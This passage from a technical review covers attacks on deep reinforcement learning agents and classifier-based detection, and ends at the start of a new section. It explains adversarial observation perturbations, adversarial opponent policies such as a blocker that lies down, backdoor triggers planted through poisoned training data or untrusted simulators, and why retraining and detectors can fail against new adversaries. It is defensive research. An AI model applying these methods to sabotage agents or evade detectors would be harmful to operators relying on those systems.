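# Detecting adversarial behaviour against deep reinforcement learning agents with classifiers, and acting on the alarm

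## How deep reinforcement learning agents are attacked and what they can see of it

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make decisions in sequence. The network acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receives a numerical reward for the results. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to increase the reward it receives. Agents trained this way have beaten champion Go players and a professional team at the video game Dota 2, and researchers are developing others for driving, negotiation and automated trading.

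A deep reinforcement learning agent can perform very well on average and still fail badly against an attacker. The attacker may tamper with what the agent observes, train an opponent to confuse it, or corrupt its training. The agent under attack is called the *victim*. One way to protect it is to run a *detector* alongside it. This is a program, often a classifier, that monitors the victim's observations, the activity inside its network or its behaviour over time, and raises an alarm when these look like an attack. The *mitigation* is what the victim or its operator then does differently, such as ignoring part of the input or switching to a more cautious policy. Both detection and mitigation depend first on what traces the attack leaves.

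### A penalty kick

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) introduced several two-player games for simulated robots. In one, a penalty shootout called Kick and Defend, a humanoid robot tries to kick a ball into a goal six units wide, and another tries to stop it.

At every time step the kicker receives an *observation*, a long list of numbers. These give the angles and velocities of the kicker's own joints, the forces acting on its body, the ball's position relative to the kicker and the goalposts, and the goalkeeper's position and joint angles. The kicker responds with an *action*, which is one control value for each of its 17 powered joints. The rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*. Here it is a neural network with some memory of earlier steps, and it outputs the centre of a probability distribution from which the program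 draws the action. The simulator then moves both bodies and the ball forward a fraction of a second, and the loop repeats. An *episode* is one run of this loop, from the start until somebody wins or time runs out.

Only at the end does the kicker receive its main *reward*: +1000 if it scored, −1000 if it did not. The goalkeeper's reward is roughly the reverse, with bonuses for touching the ball and for still standing at the end. The record of observations and actions over an episode, or over part of one, is a *trajectory*. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

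$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 (0.995 in these games), so that a reward counts for a little less the later it arrives.

A robot that cannot walk will almost never score by luck, so Bansal and colleagues gave small extra rewards for things like standing and moving forward during roughly the first 10 to 15% of training, and phased them out. After that, the agents learned mostly by *self-play*, each facing randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. This exposed them to a wide range of play, so the resulting policies should handle unfamiliar play well. Bansal and colleagues published the trained policies, which later became the standard victims in this field. The same collection supplies the *ordinary opponents*, which are policies that learned to play the game well but were not trained to beat a particular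 victim.

### What the attacker controls

An attacker can interfere with the kicker's loop at several points. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. New variants keep appearing, such as the adversary in *When Actions Disappear* (2026), which removes some of the moves available to agents in poker and other games. Three attacks matter most for detection, and they differ in whether the attacker controls the victim's input, an opponent's actions or the victim's training.

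**Observation perturbation** is a small change made directly to the victim's input so that it chooses a bad action. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, carried the idea over from image classifiers to agents that play Atari games from the screen. Their attack computes

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

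and adds $\eta$ to the screen image $x$. Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for its output, a weighting over the possible actions. The loss $J$ is small when the network puts nearly all its weight on the action it currently prefers, so the gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a change would weaken that preference. The attack moves every pixel by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in its own worst direction.

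Huang and colleagues tried this on four games and three training algorithms. With pixel brightness running from 0 to 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 was in many cases enough to cut the agent's score by half or more. Neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so storing the picture in that format erases the perturbation. A detector would therefore have to read the exact numbers that enter the network. Another version of the attack changes a few pixels by a lot. In the table-tennis game Pong, it added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent then missed the real one.

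The attacker does not need the victim's weights. Perturbations computed on a separately trained policy for the same game also worked on the victim, though less well. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refines this approach, using substitute policies to attack agents in two Atari games, Pong and Qbert.

The weak point of these attacks is that the attacker must be able to change the numbers in another agent's input. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, points out that other drivers can influence what a self-driving car's camera records, but they cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear. An **adversarial policy** needs no such access. It is the policy of an opponent that an attacker has trained to make one particular victim fail, using only legal actions in the environment they share. Everything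 the victim observes is then true, including the position of an opponent lying on the ground.

An attacker plants a **backdoor** during training, and it stays dormant until a trigger appears. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) describes a backdoored policy as a combination of a competent policy that plays to win and one built to lose, which takes over whenever the trigger is present. The trigger can be a pattern of pixels in the observation. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) planted backdoors by altering as little as 0.025% of the training data, along with some of the rewards. The trigger can also be another agent's behaviour. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) trained victims for four competitive games to start losing when the opponent performed certain actions, which lowered the victims' win rate by 17% to 37%.

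Attackers usually get in through something that other people use for convenience. *PNAct* (2025) considers a user who outsources training or downloads a trained policy from a third party, while in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) the attacker gets in through the simulator in which the agent learns. The trigger can also be physical. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) demonstrated printable triggers on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

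A well-made backdoor is hard to find because the policy performs about as well as a clean one until the trigger appears, so testing it in normal play does not reveal the backdoor. A detector that watches the running agent has to catch the change in behaviour as it happens.

### The blocker that lies down

The adversarial policy is the strangest of these attacks, and the one for which it is least obvious that a detector would have any signal to detect. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) established the attack, using agents published by Bansal and colleagues as victims.

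Their attacker controls the opponent and can play against the victim as often as it likes, without access to the victim's weights or activations. The victim's policy is frozen: it does not learn during the attack. That is a realistic assumption, since developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then fix it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. It also makes the attacker's job much easier. In a two-player game the next state depends on both players' actions, which one can write as $T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$, with $s$ for the current state of the game, $a_\alpha$ for the adversary's action and $a_\nu$ for the victim's. If the victim always draws its action from the same distribution $\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$, the attacker can fold that draw into the environment:

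$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

The attacker can now treat the victim as part of the physics, like the ball, which leaves an ordinary single-player reinforcement learning problem that any standard algorithm can handle. Gleave and colleagues used the same algorithm that had trained the victims, with a positive reward at the end of an episode for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw. They trained each adversary for 20 million time steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The victims had trained for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps, so each adversary needed under 3% as many.

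The clearest result comes from You Shall Not Pass, in which a blocker tries to stop the victim, a runner, from reaching a finish line. An ordinary blocker wins 47% of episodes. The adversarial blocker wins 86% without ever standing up. It drops to the ground and ends in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. In Kick and Defend, the adversarial goalkeeper also stays on the ground. In Sumo Humans, a wrestling game, a player that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. This worked well against one victim, which fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle the adversary. Against the other two victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of episodes, less than the ordinary opponents did.

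Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims lose to any unfamiliar opponent by pitting them against one that moved at random and one that hung limp. In You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, these opponents won less than 1% of the time, so the runner does not fall over merely because it has never met a blocker on the ground. The evidence is weaker in Kick and Defend, where the random and limp goalkeepers won as many as 30% to 50% of episodes, so some of the adversary's success in that game may be due to the kicker's ordinary clumsiness.

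The adversary's success also depends on the agents' bodies. When Gleave and colleagues replaced the humanoid sumo wrestlers with four-legged "ants", the adversary did much worse. They attribute this to dimension. The victim's observation describes the ant's joint positions with 15 numbers and the humanoid's with 24, so an ant adversary has fewer numbers to manipulate. Ants are presumably also harder to knock over, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension very well.

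### Blinding the victim

If the adversary wins because of what the victim sees of it, a victim that cannot see it should be safe. Gleave and colleagues tested this by *masking*, or replacing the opponent's observed position with a fixed value, here a typical starting position. The rest of the observation and the victim's policy stay the same.

| Opponent in You Shall Not Pass | Opponent's wins, normal victim | Opponent's wins, masked victim |
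|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 86% | about 1% |
| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |

The masked runner beats the adversary in 99% of episodes, because the adversary never blocks anything and a runner that ignores it can run past. But a runner that cannot see a competent blocker loses to it far more often (second row). Gleave compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors, since the adversary beats the normal victim, the masked victim beats the adversary, and the ordinary opponent beats the masked victim.

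Masking is therefore a poor permanent defence unless nearly every opponent is an adversary. It looks much better as a response to an alarm, because the victim would use it only when it had some reason to. The four percentages in the table are enough to work out how reliable the alarm would have to be.

A later re-implementation, Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, suggests some caution about generalising this result. It reproduced the result in You Shall Not Pass, where the masked victim again won about 99% of episodes against the adversary. Masking reduced the victim's wins against its ordinary opponent from about half to between a fifth and a quarter (the team's text and table give slightly different figures). In the other games masking did not work. In Kick and Defend, it reduced the first kicker's win rate against its ordinary goalkeeper from 58.1%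 to 4.2%. The team attributes this to the observations giving the opponent's position relative to the victim, so that a constant value makes the goalkeeper appear to move with the kicker. According to the team, Gleave and colleagues had updated the relative position as the victim moved. If so, this one implementation detail can determine whether masking protects the victim or severely weakens it.

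### The trace in the network

Every observation that an adversarial policy produces is genuine, but the victim's *activations* turned out to contain evidence of the attack. These are the outputs of the units in its policy network for a given observation. Gleave and colleagues joined the activations of two 64-unit layers into one vector $h$ of 128 numbers per time step, and recorded 20,000 steps of each victim's play against each of several opponents.

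They then fitted a density model to the activations from play against one ordinary opponent. The model, a Gaussian mixture, describes the data as 20 overlapping bell-shaped clouds:

$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k \, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Each cloud has a weight $w_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a shape $\Sigma_k$. The likelihood $p(h)$ is high for activations that resemble the ones in the original recording and low for activations far from every cloud. Fitting the clouds uses no examples of attacks.

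The model assigned the lowest likelihood to the activations that the adversary induced. Activations induced by other ordinary opponents, which the model had not seen, were almost as likely as those from held-out play against the original opponent. The attack therefore has a measurable effect on the activations, and Safe RL Team found similar results when it repeated the analysis.

Two further results show that it would be hard to turn this density model into an alarm. The activations induced by the random opponent were only slightly more likely than those induced by the adversary, although the random opponent is harmless in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Humans, the activations induced by unfamiliar ordinary opponents were as unlikely as those induced by the random one. The model measures how unfamiliar the victim's internal state is, and a clumsy or new opponent can make it unfamiliar just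 as an attack can. Gleave and colleagues were trying to explain the attack and did not build a detector, so they did not report how many attacked episodes such a model would catch.

An *anomaly detector* uses a model of this sort, fitted only to normal play, to flag whatever departs from normal. A *supervised classifier* is instead trained on labelled examples of both attacked and normal play. It can in principle learn to tell an adversary from a harmless oddity, provided that examples of the adversary are available for training.

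### Why not just retrain the victim?

A seemingly simpler alternative to detection is to retrain the victim, which Gleave and colleagues also tried. They trained the You Shall Not Pass runner for another 20 million steps against its adversary, and the adversary's win rate fell to around 10%. A runner that trained against the adversary alone lost its ability to play against ordinary opponents. One that faced the adversary in about half of its episodes kept most of its skill, though the ordinary opponent won 57% of the time, about ten percentage points more than before.

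Gleave and colleagues then ran the attack again on the retrained runners and found new adversaries that won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversaries lay on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first had made it fall without contact. The researchers took this as a sign that retraining had closed off attacks that rely only on confusing the runner, and they hoped that more retraining would help further.

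Later experience with Go is not encouraging on that point. The developer of KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, added positions from known adversaries to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new adversary still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. After the developer added that adversary's games too, another adversary won 56% against the May 2024 version, even with KataGo's search set very deep. These win rates were lower than against a KataGo without this training, so the training helped, but the same method could still find new adversaries. A detector trained on known adversaries could well fail against new ones too.

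### Counting the errors

A detector usually produces a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a *threshold*. A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when there is no attack, and a *miss* is an attack that raises no alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so one error rate is not very informative without the other. Many studies avoid choosing a threshold and report the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and random guessing gives 0.5; Guo and Huang count defences that score near 0.5 as complete failures. The AUROC does not account for how rare attacks are or how much harm each kind of error does. It also leaves out the *detection delay*, the number of time steps between the start of an attack and the alarm, which matters a lot if the runner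 will fall within the first few seconds.

### Bystanders and partners

The adversaries in these robot games had to play against their victims, but more recent ones do not. Peng, Zheng and colleagues trained bystanders that take no part in the victim's task (*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The bystanders cut victims' win rates from 95% or more to 10% or less on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, and from 100% to 12% in a simulated highway-driving task. Cooperative agents are vulnerable too. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a victim in the cooking game Overcooked that earned a reward of 4.6 with an adversarial partner, compared with 240 when it played with a copy of itself.

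## A penalty kicker that classifies its goalkeeper

Gleave and colleagues suggested that their density model might also work as an alarm, so that the victim could switch to a more conservative policy. Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion (2023), in *A Classification Based Approach to Identifying and Mitigating Adversarial Behaviours*, built a similar agent that uses a supervised classifier instead of the density model. Their victim is the kicker in Kick and Defend. During play, the classifier estimates whether the goalkeeper is adversarial. Once it flags the goalkeeper, the kicker stops using the goalkeeper's observed position.

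The classifier raised an alarm in more than 90% of attacked episodes, and the kicker's average win rate against adversarial goalkeepers rose from 55% to 72%. However, the classifier's training data included data from every goalkeeper in these tests, so the results are weak evidence about how it would handle a new adversary.

### Nine thousand episodes

The researchers used only players that others had trained. Three kickers and three ordinary goalkeepers came from the collection published by Bansal and colleagues, and three adversarial goalkeepers came from Gleave and colleagues. Each kicker played 500 episodes against each goalkeeper, giving 4,500 episodes with an adversary (3 × 3 × 500) and 4,500 without. Each episode has one label, the type of goalkeeper.

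Each adversary trained against a single kicker, so at most three of the nine attacked pairings match an adversary with its original victim. In the rest, the attack has to work on a kicker that the adversary never trained against.

At every time step, the researchers recorded the kicker's 384-number observation and the 128 activations it produced in the kicker's policy network. They trained separate classifiers on the observations and the activations.

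The classifier's 384 input numbers describe the kicker's own body as well as the goalkeeper's, though Caulfield Curley and colleagues present them mainly as a record of the goalkeeper's joints, together with the ball's position and some forces. According to Gleave and colleagues, the only information about the opponent is the positions of its joints, which take up 24 numbers in the humanoid sumo game. If Kick and Defend uses the same encoding, only about 6% of the classifier's input describes the goalkeeper, and most of the rest describes the kicker. The classifier could then detect an attack from the kicker's stumbling as well as from the goalkeeper's contortions. The same applies to the activations, because they depend on the whole observation.

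### Why a single time step is not enough

The researchers first tried to classify the goalkeeper from the activations at a single time step. They used 70% of the data for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and compared four standard algorithms. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and k-nearest neighbours assigns the most common label among the most similar training examples. Logistic regression separates the classes with one flat boundary, and Gaussian naive Bayes fits a separate bell curve to each activation.

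| Algorithm | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.9% | 71.1% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 79.2% | 64.6% |
| Logistic regression | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 56.9% | 56.8% |

The random forest had nearly memorised its training examples, and most of what it memorised did not apply to new ones. Logistic regression did equally badly on training and new examples, which suggests that no flat boundary separates the two kinds of activation.

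Even 71% is less impressive than it looks. Attacked episodes lasted 296 steps on average and ordinary ones 184, so about 62% of time steps come from attacked episodes. Unless the researchers balanced the classes, which they do not mention doing, a program that always answered "adversarial" would be right 62% of the time. By that standard, logistic regression and k-nearest neighbours learned almost nothing, and naive Bayes did worse than always answering "adversarial".

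The random forest also labelled many ordinary steps as adversarial. Caulfield Curley and colleagues considered these false alarms more harmful than missed attacks, because a false alarm makes the kicker ignore a competent goalkeeper, while a kicker that does not react to an attack would probably lose anyway.

They attribute the poor accuracy to overlap between the two kinds of activation. They used t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional data on a flat plot so that similar points stay close together, and found adversarial and ordinary points mixed throughout. They concluded that the attack resembles normal play with small changes. Gleave and colleagues had found a clear separation in the same kind of plot, but they plotted one kicker at a time. A plot that pools several kickers would be harder to read, which may account for the difference.

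Weak evidence from single steps can still add up over an episode. Suppose that $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the inputs at successive steps, and that each is independent of the others once the type of goalkeeper is fixed. Then

$$\log \frac{P(\text{adv} \mid x_{1:T})}{P(\text{ord} \mid x_{1:T})} = \log \frac{P(\text{adv})}{P(\text{ord})} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p(x_t \mid \text{adv})}{p(x_t \mid \text{ord})}$$

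so every step moves the balance a little towards "adversarial" or "ordinary". Under this assumption, a majority vote over 35 steps by a classifier that is right 71% of the time would be right more than 99% of the time.

In practice, time steps are far from independent. The bodies barely move between steps, so a pose that misleads the classifier once will probably mislead it again at the next step. But the order of the poses contains information that a simple sum discards. A goalkeeper that dives for the ball and one that collapses at the start may end up in similar positions through different sequences of poses.

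### A classifier with memory

The researchers therefore switched to an *LSTM* (long short-term memory network), a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. At step $t$ it combines the new input $x_t$ with its own previous output $h_{t-1}$ to compute three "gates", each a list of numbers between 0 and 1:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_f), \quad i_t = \sigma(W_i[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_i), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_o[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_o)$$

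It then updates its memory $c_t$ and computes a new output:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W_c[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_c), \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, $i_t$ how much new information to add, and $o_t$ how much of the memory to pass on. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$.

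The memory here has 100 units, so the network is small, with about 194,000 weights when it takes observations as input and 92,000 when it takes activations. A final unit turns $h_t$ into a score $p_t$ between 0 ("adversarial") and 1 ("ordinary").

To train the network, the researchers rescaled every input to the range from 0 to 1, because some joint angles ran from −120 to 120 while other values stayed between −1 and 1. They padded shorter episodes to the maximum of 500 steps with filler that the network skips. They used the default settings of Keras, a standard machine-learning library, and went through the training data ten times. On complete test episodes, the classifier was right 98.0% of the time when given activations and 98.4% when given observations.

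This is a large improvement on 71%, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from remembering the order of events. The researchers did not report how well a simple vote over the random forest's single-step predictions would do.

The length of an episode is also a clue. The median attacked episode lasted 272.5 steps and the median ordinary one 171.5. Safe RL Team noticed in its own version of the game that a kicker facing an adversary often stays upright but doesn't kick the ball before time runs out. An LSTM can in effect count steps, so a classifier that receives the whole episode could get some of its accuracy from the length alone. A classifier that works during play benefits less from this, because the episode's final length is not yet available.

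### Deciding during play

The kicker needs an answer while it can still score. Caulfield Curley and colleagues kept the trained network as it was and added a decision rule, which runs at every time step:

1. Rescale the latest input, using the smallest and largest values from the training data.
2. Run the LSTM over all the steps of the episode so far and record its score.
3. Average the last 35 scores.
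4. If the average is below a lower threshold, declare the goalkeeper adversarial. If it is above an upper threshold, declare the goalkeeper ordinary. Otherwise, wait for the next step.

In symbols, the rule compares

$$\bar{p}_t = \frac{1}{35} \sum_{k=t-34}^{t} p_k$$

with the two thresholds. The first verdict is final. If the episode ends before the average crosses either threshold, the episode counts as undecided. The averaging prevents one extreme score from triggering a verdict, but it also delays every decision and leaves very short episodes undecided.

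The researchers first ran the rule on 250 recorded episodes, with activations as input and the lower threshold fixed at 0.05. They compared three upper thresholds by counting the correct verdicts at successive points in the episodes.

| Upper threshold | Correct at 20% of episode | At 40% | At 60% | At 80% | At the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 | 163 | 208 | 236 | 239 | 7 |
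| 0.8 | 16 | 109 | 166 | 203 | 244 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 86 | 118 | 135 | 194 | 1 |

The rule decides fastest at a threshold of 0.7, but it makes seven errors, five of them in the first fifth of the episode. Raising the threshold to 0.9 avoids no more errors than 0.8 does and leaves 55 episodes undecided. The researchers chose 0.8 because they considered a wrong decision much more harmful than a slightly late one.

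At that setting the rule was right in 98.4% of attacked episodes and 96.7% of ordinary ones. It misclassified one episode, which had an ordinary goalkeeper, and left five undecided, three of which had ended in under 40 steps. The totals match the table's row for 0.8, so the researchers seem to have chosen the threshold and measured its accuracy on the same episodes, which would make the figures slightly optimistic.

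For observation inputs, the researchers raised the upper threshold to 0.975. The rule then correctly classified 96.9% of attacked episodes and 98.4% of ordinary ones, and left the rest undecided.

With activations, correct alarms came on average 35.9% of the way through an attacked episode, or after roughly 106 steps at the average episode length. With observations, they came at 30.4%, or after roughly 90 steps. Recognising an ordinary goalkeeper took 64.2% of the episode with activations and 35.9% with observations. Caulfield Curley and colleagues infer that the adversary has no single decisive move and that the kicker has time to respond. The percentages alone cannot establish this because they do not show when the kicker loses its chance to score, so the effect on the win rate is better evidence.

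### The classifier inside the kicker

For the main test, the researchers built the classifier into the kicker and played 4,500 new episodes against each type of goalkeeper, once with each kind of input. They changed the thresholds again.

| Test | Input | "Adversarial" below | "Ordinary" above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded episodes | Activations | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Recorded episodes | Observations | 0.05 (apparently unchanged) | 0.975 |
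| Inside the kicker | Activations | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Inside the kicker | Observations | 0.15 | 0.95 |

*Know Your Enemy* (2023), a two-page summary by the same researchers, and their student abstract of the same name both give only the thresholds 0.05 and 0.8 and then report the results from inside the kicker. Anyone repeating the experiment from either summary would use thresholds that the long version gives for a different test.

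| Input | Goalkeeper | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Adversarial | 90.42% | 0% | 9.57% |
| Observations | Ordinary | 98.11% | 0% | 1.88% |
| Activations | Adversarial | 92.4% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Activations | Ordinary | 95.3% | 2.6% | 1.9% |

Caulfield Curley and colleagues emphasise that the observation classifier made no wrong predictions in 9,000 episodes. It therefore raised no false alarms in the 4,500 ordinary episodes, which is a good result. During an attack, though, an undecided prediction has the same effect as a wrong one, because the kicker carries on as usual either way. If both count as misses, the observation classifier missed 9.6% of attacks and the activation classifier missed 7.6%. The activation classifier caught more attacks but also raised about 117 false alarms in the 4,500 ordinary episodes.

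Both classifiers missed more attacks here than on the recorded episodes. This is odd for observations, because the researchers had apparently raised the lower threshold from 0.05 to 0.15, which should make alarms easier to trigger. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and the researchers offer no other explanation.

### Masking after the alarm

The mitigation uses the same masking as Gleave and colleagues, but applies it only after an alarm instead of permanently. The kicker stores the goalkeeper's position at the start of each episode. If the classifier labels the goalkeeper adversarial, the stored position replaces the observed one for the rest of the episode.

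The researchers measured the kicker's win rate in all nine attacked pairings, over 500 episodes each.

| Kicker | Average win rate | Lowest of nine pairings | Highest of nine pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 55.3% | 24.8% | 65.2% |
| Masking after an alarm from observations | 72.1% | 58.8% | 81.4% |
| Masking after an alarm from activations | 72.5% | 63.2% | 84.8% |

The researchers describe the improvement as "approximately 17%", meaning percentage points. It is far too large to be due to chance over 4,500 episodes, but the difference between 72.1% and 72.5% could easily be.

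Masking helped most where the attack was strongest, as it should if it counteracts the attack. In the worst pairing, the undefended kicker won only 24.8% of episodes. With the observation classifier, the lowest win rate in any pairing was 58.8%, so that pairing gained at least 34 points. The other eight gained at most about 15 points on average.

The kicker still fails to win in more than a quarter of episodes. Missed and late alarms must account for some of these failures, but these kickers are not very reliable even without an attack. The shortest episodes last a single step because the kicker falls over immediately. Safe RL Team found that its kickers won only 45% to 68% of episodes against a random goalkeeper. This kicker's 72% win rate is above that range, so a perfect detector might not add much, although comparisons between separate experiments are rough.

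A more serious problem is that the attack looks weak in this experiment. In slides for a talk, Gleave and colleagues report that the adversarial goalkeeper won 93% of episodes against the median kicker, and that an ordinary goalkeeper won 80%. The kicker therefore won at most 7% against the adversary and 20% against the ordinary goalkeeper. Yet the undefended kickers of Caulfield Curley and colleagues won 55.3% against the same adversaries. Some of the gap may come from pairings in which the adversary faces a kicker it did not train against. But even in the kicker's worst of the nine pairings, it won 24.8%, more than three times the 7% maximum implied by the slides.

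The researchers do not report the kickers' win rate against ordinary goalkeepers, which would help to interpret this result. If it was near 20%, the adversaries were on average easier opponents than the ordinary goalkeepers, even before any masking. The improvement would then mostly show that a kicker scores more often when it ignores a goalkeeper that is lying on the ground. The kickers also won 55.3% of the time without any defence, which undercuts the argument that missed detections matter little because the kicker would lose anyway.

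### Missing comparisons

The classifier is supposed to let the kicker benefit from masking against adversaries without harming its ordinary play. The researchers measured win rates only against adversaries, so they did not directly test the effect on ordinary play.

The other half can be estimated from the error table. The observation classifier raised no false alarms, so it should not have lowered the kicker's win rate against these three ordinary goalkeepers. The activation classifier raised false alarms in 2.6% of ordinary episodes. Even if the kicker would have won all of those episodes and masking made it lose them, its win rate would fall by only 2.6 points. The omission therefore does not threaten the result, at least for goalkeepers the classifier was trained on.

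The more important omission is an always-masked kicker, which would ignore every goalkeeper from the first step and so need no classifier. If it also won about 72% of its episodes against adversaries, the classifier's only benefit would be to preserve performance in ordinary play. If it won more, the difference would show how much waiting for an alarm lowers the win rate.

Safe RL Team tested always-masked kickers against its own adversaries. Averaged over nine pairings, the kickers won about 29% of episodes without masking and about 19% with it. The results varied widely, from 0.1% in one masked pairing to 58.8% in another. Permanent masking therefore made these kickers worse against the opponents it was meant to protect them from, while masking after an alarm clearly helped in the 2023 study.

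The difference may come from how relative positions were handled, which the team blames for its poor results. Caulfield Curley and colleagues also stored the initial value and reused it, but it is unclear whether they adjusted it as the kicker moved. Timing may also explain the difference, because a kicker that masks after 90 steps has had accurate information while approaching the ball and may need the frozen value only for the final kick. Running both kinds of masking in the same set-up would distinguish these explanations.

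### Goalkeepers the classifier has not met

Every adversary in the tests also appeared in the training data. The same nine attacked pairings and nine ordinary pairings supplied the episodes for training, for the recorded tests and for the tests inside the kicker. The tests show that the classifier works on new episodes between familiar players, but it could do this by learning to recognise six particular goalkeepers, without learning anything general about adversarial play.

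A simple check, using the existing recordings, would be to train the classifier on two of the adversaries and test it on the third, then repeat this for each adversary. Holding out each ordinary goalkeeper in the same way would show whether an unfamiliar but competent player sets off the alarm.

The classifier may raise few false alarms on unfamiliar ordinary goalkeepers, since Gleave and colleagues' density model rated such goalkeepers as nearly normal. The model did not rate unfamiliar opponents that way in Sumo Humans, where the same classifier might raise many more false alarms. There is no comparable evidence that the classifier would recognise new adversaries, and the ones that tripped the retrained runner show how much a new adversary can differ from an old one.

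Caulfield Curley and colleagues came closest to testing a different kind of opponent when they used a goalkeeper that moves at random. They recorded 500 episodes against it and retrained both classifiers with these episodes included, this time to classify opponents as ordinary, adversarial or random. Both classifiers separated ordinary goalkeepers well from the other two types, but were less reliable at separating adversarial from random ones. The activation classifier was the weaker of the two at this, with only 68% accuracy on those two classes.

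The density model had the same difficulty, and labelled examples did not remove it. This may be partly because there were only 500 random episodes. Still, the result suggests that much of what the classifier learns is how ordinary goalkeepers play, and that it places everything else in or near the adversarial class.

Caulfield Curley and colleagues argue that random opponents are rare, since trained agents pursue rewards and people have no reason to act at random. They also argue that a false alarm would do no harm here, because a kicker can safely ignore a random goalkeeper. They therefore propose to leave random play out of future classifiers.

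Neither reason is very convincing. Opponents that act literally at random are rare, but beginners, malfunctioning robots and people who slip are not, and a random goalkeeper roughly approximates all of them. Ignoring a harmless opponent also lowered the win rate in Safe RL Team's version of the game. Its three kickers won 62%, 45% and 68% of episodes against a random goalkeeper normally, and 41%, 13% and 18% when always masked. The implementation problem with relative positions may have caused these drops, but in that case the harm from a false alarm also depends on how relative positions are implemented.

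### What the classifier picks up

To find out which observations matter, the researchers used *permutation importance*. They shuffled the values of one of the 384 inputs within every episode and ran the classifier again. A large drop in accuracy would mean the classifier relies on that input.

Shuffling the most important input reduced accuracy by about one percentage point from a baseline of 98.0%, and shuffling the least helpful one increased it by about the same amount. Changes this small make sense if many inputs contain overlapping information. When a knee angle becomes useless, the classifier can still use the hip, the torso and the velocities. Shuffling within an episode also preserves the input's average value and destroys only its timing. The researchers suggest that a classifier with fewer inputs might do as well or better, which is plausible, though they did not test it.

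The inputs they highlight include the rotations of both knees, the abdomen and the right shoulder. The shoulder intrigues them because an ordinary goalkeeper almost always saves with its legs, and they conclude that abnormal shoulder movement may be one of the main things that disrupt the kicker.

This interpretation has two problems. Permutation importance measures what the classifier uses to recognise the attack, which may not be what makes the attack work. The shoulder also may not belong to the goalkeeper. The four inputs are numbers 9, 13, 17 and 18, near the start of the list. In the Farama Foundation's documentation for a standard version of the simulated humanoid, the observation starts with the robot's own joint positions. If Kick and Defend follows the same order, the classifier was using the kicker's knees, abdomen and shoulder. It would then be detecting the attack partly from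 its effect on the victim, which would help explain why an alarm takes around 90 steps.

### Would it transfer to another agent?

Caulfield Curley and colleagues prefer activations to observations for future use, although the two performed about equally well. They point out that any agent with a neural network has activations, but a self-driving car will never have millimetre-precise measurements of every joint in a pedestrian's body. They expect an activation classifier to carry over to other tasks, provided the agents share an architecture. They concede that observations are easier to interpret, since "the right elbow is moving fast" means more to a person than "activation 99 is high".

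They did not test this transfer, and there is good reason to doubt it, because the units in a neural network have no fixed roles. If two kickers with the same architecture train separately, unit 99 may respond to the ball in one and to the kicker's balance in the other. Observations, however, mean the same thing for every kicker because the game defines them. The activation classifier worked for three different kickers, but it had trained on examples from all three. Transfer seems more likely between agents that descend from the same trained network, such as a policy and a slightly retrained copy of it.

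A test would again need little new data, since the classifier could be trained on the activations of two kickers and applied to the third. The researchers' intended next step was instead to penalise an adversary during its training whenever the classifier recognises it. They do not appear to have published a follow-up of either kind.

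## Atari players whose screen images are tampered with

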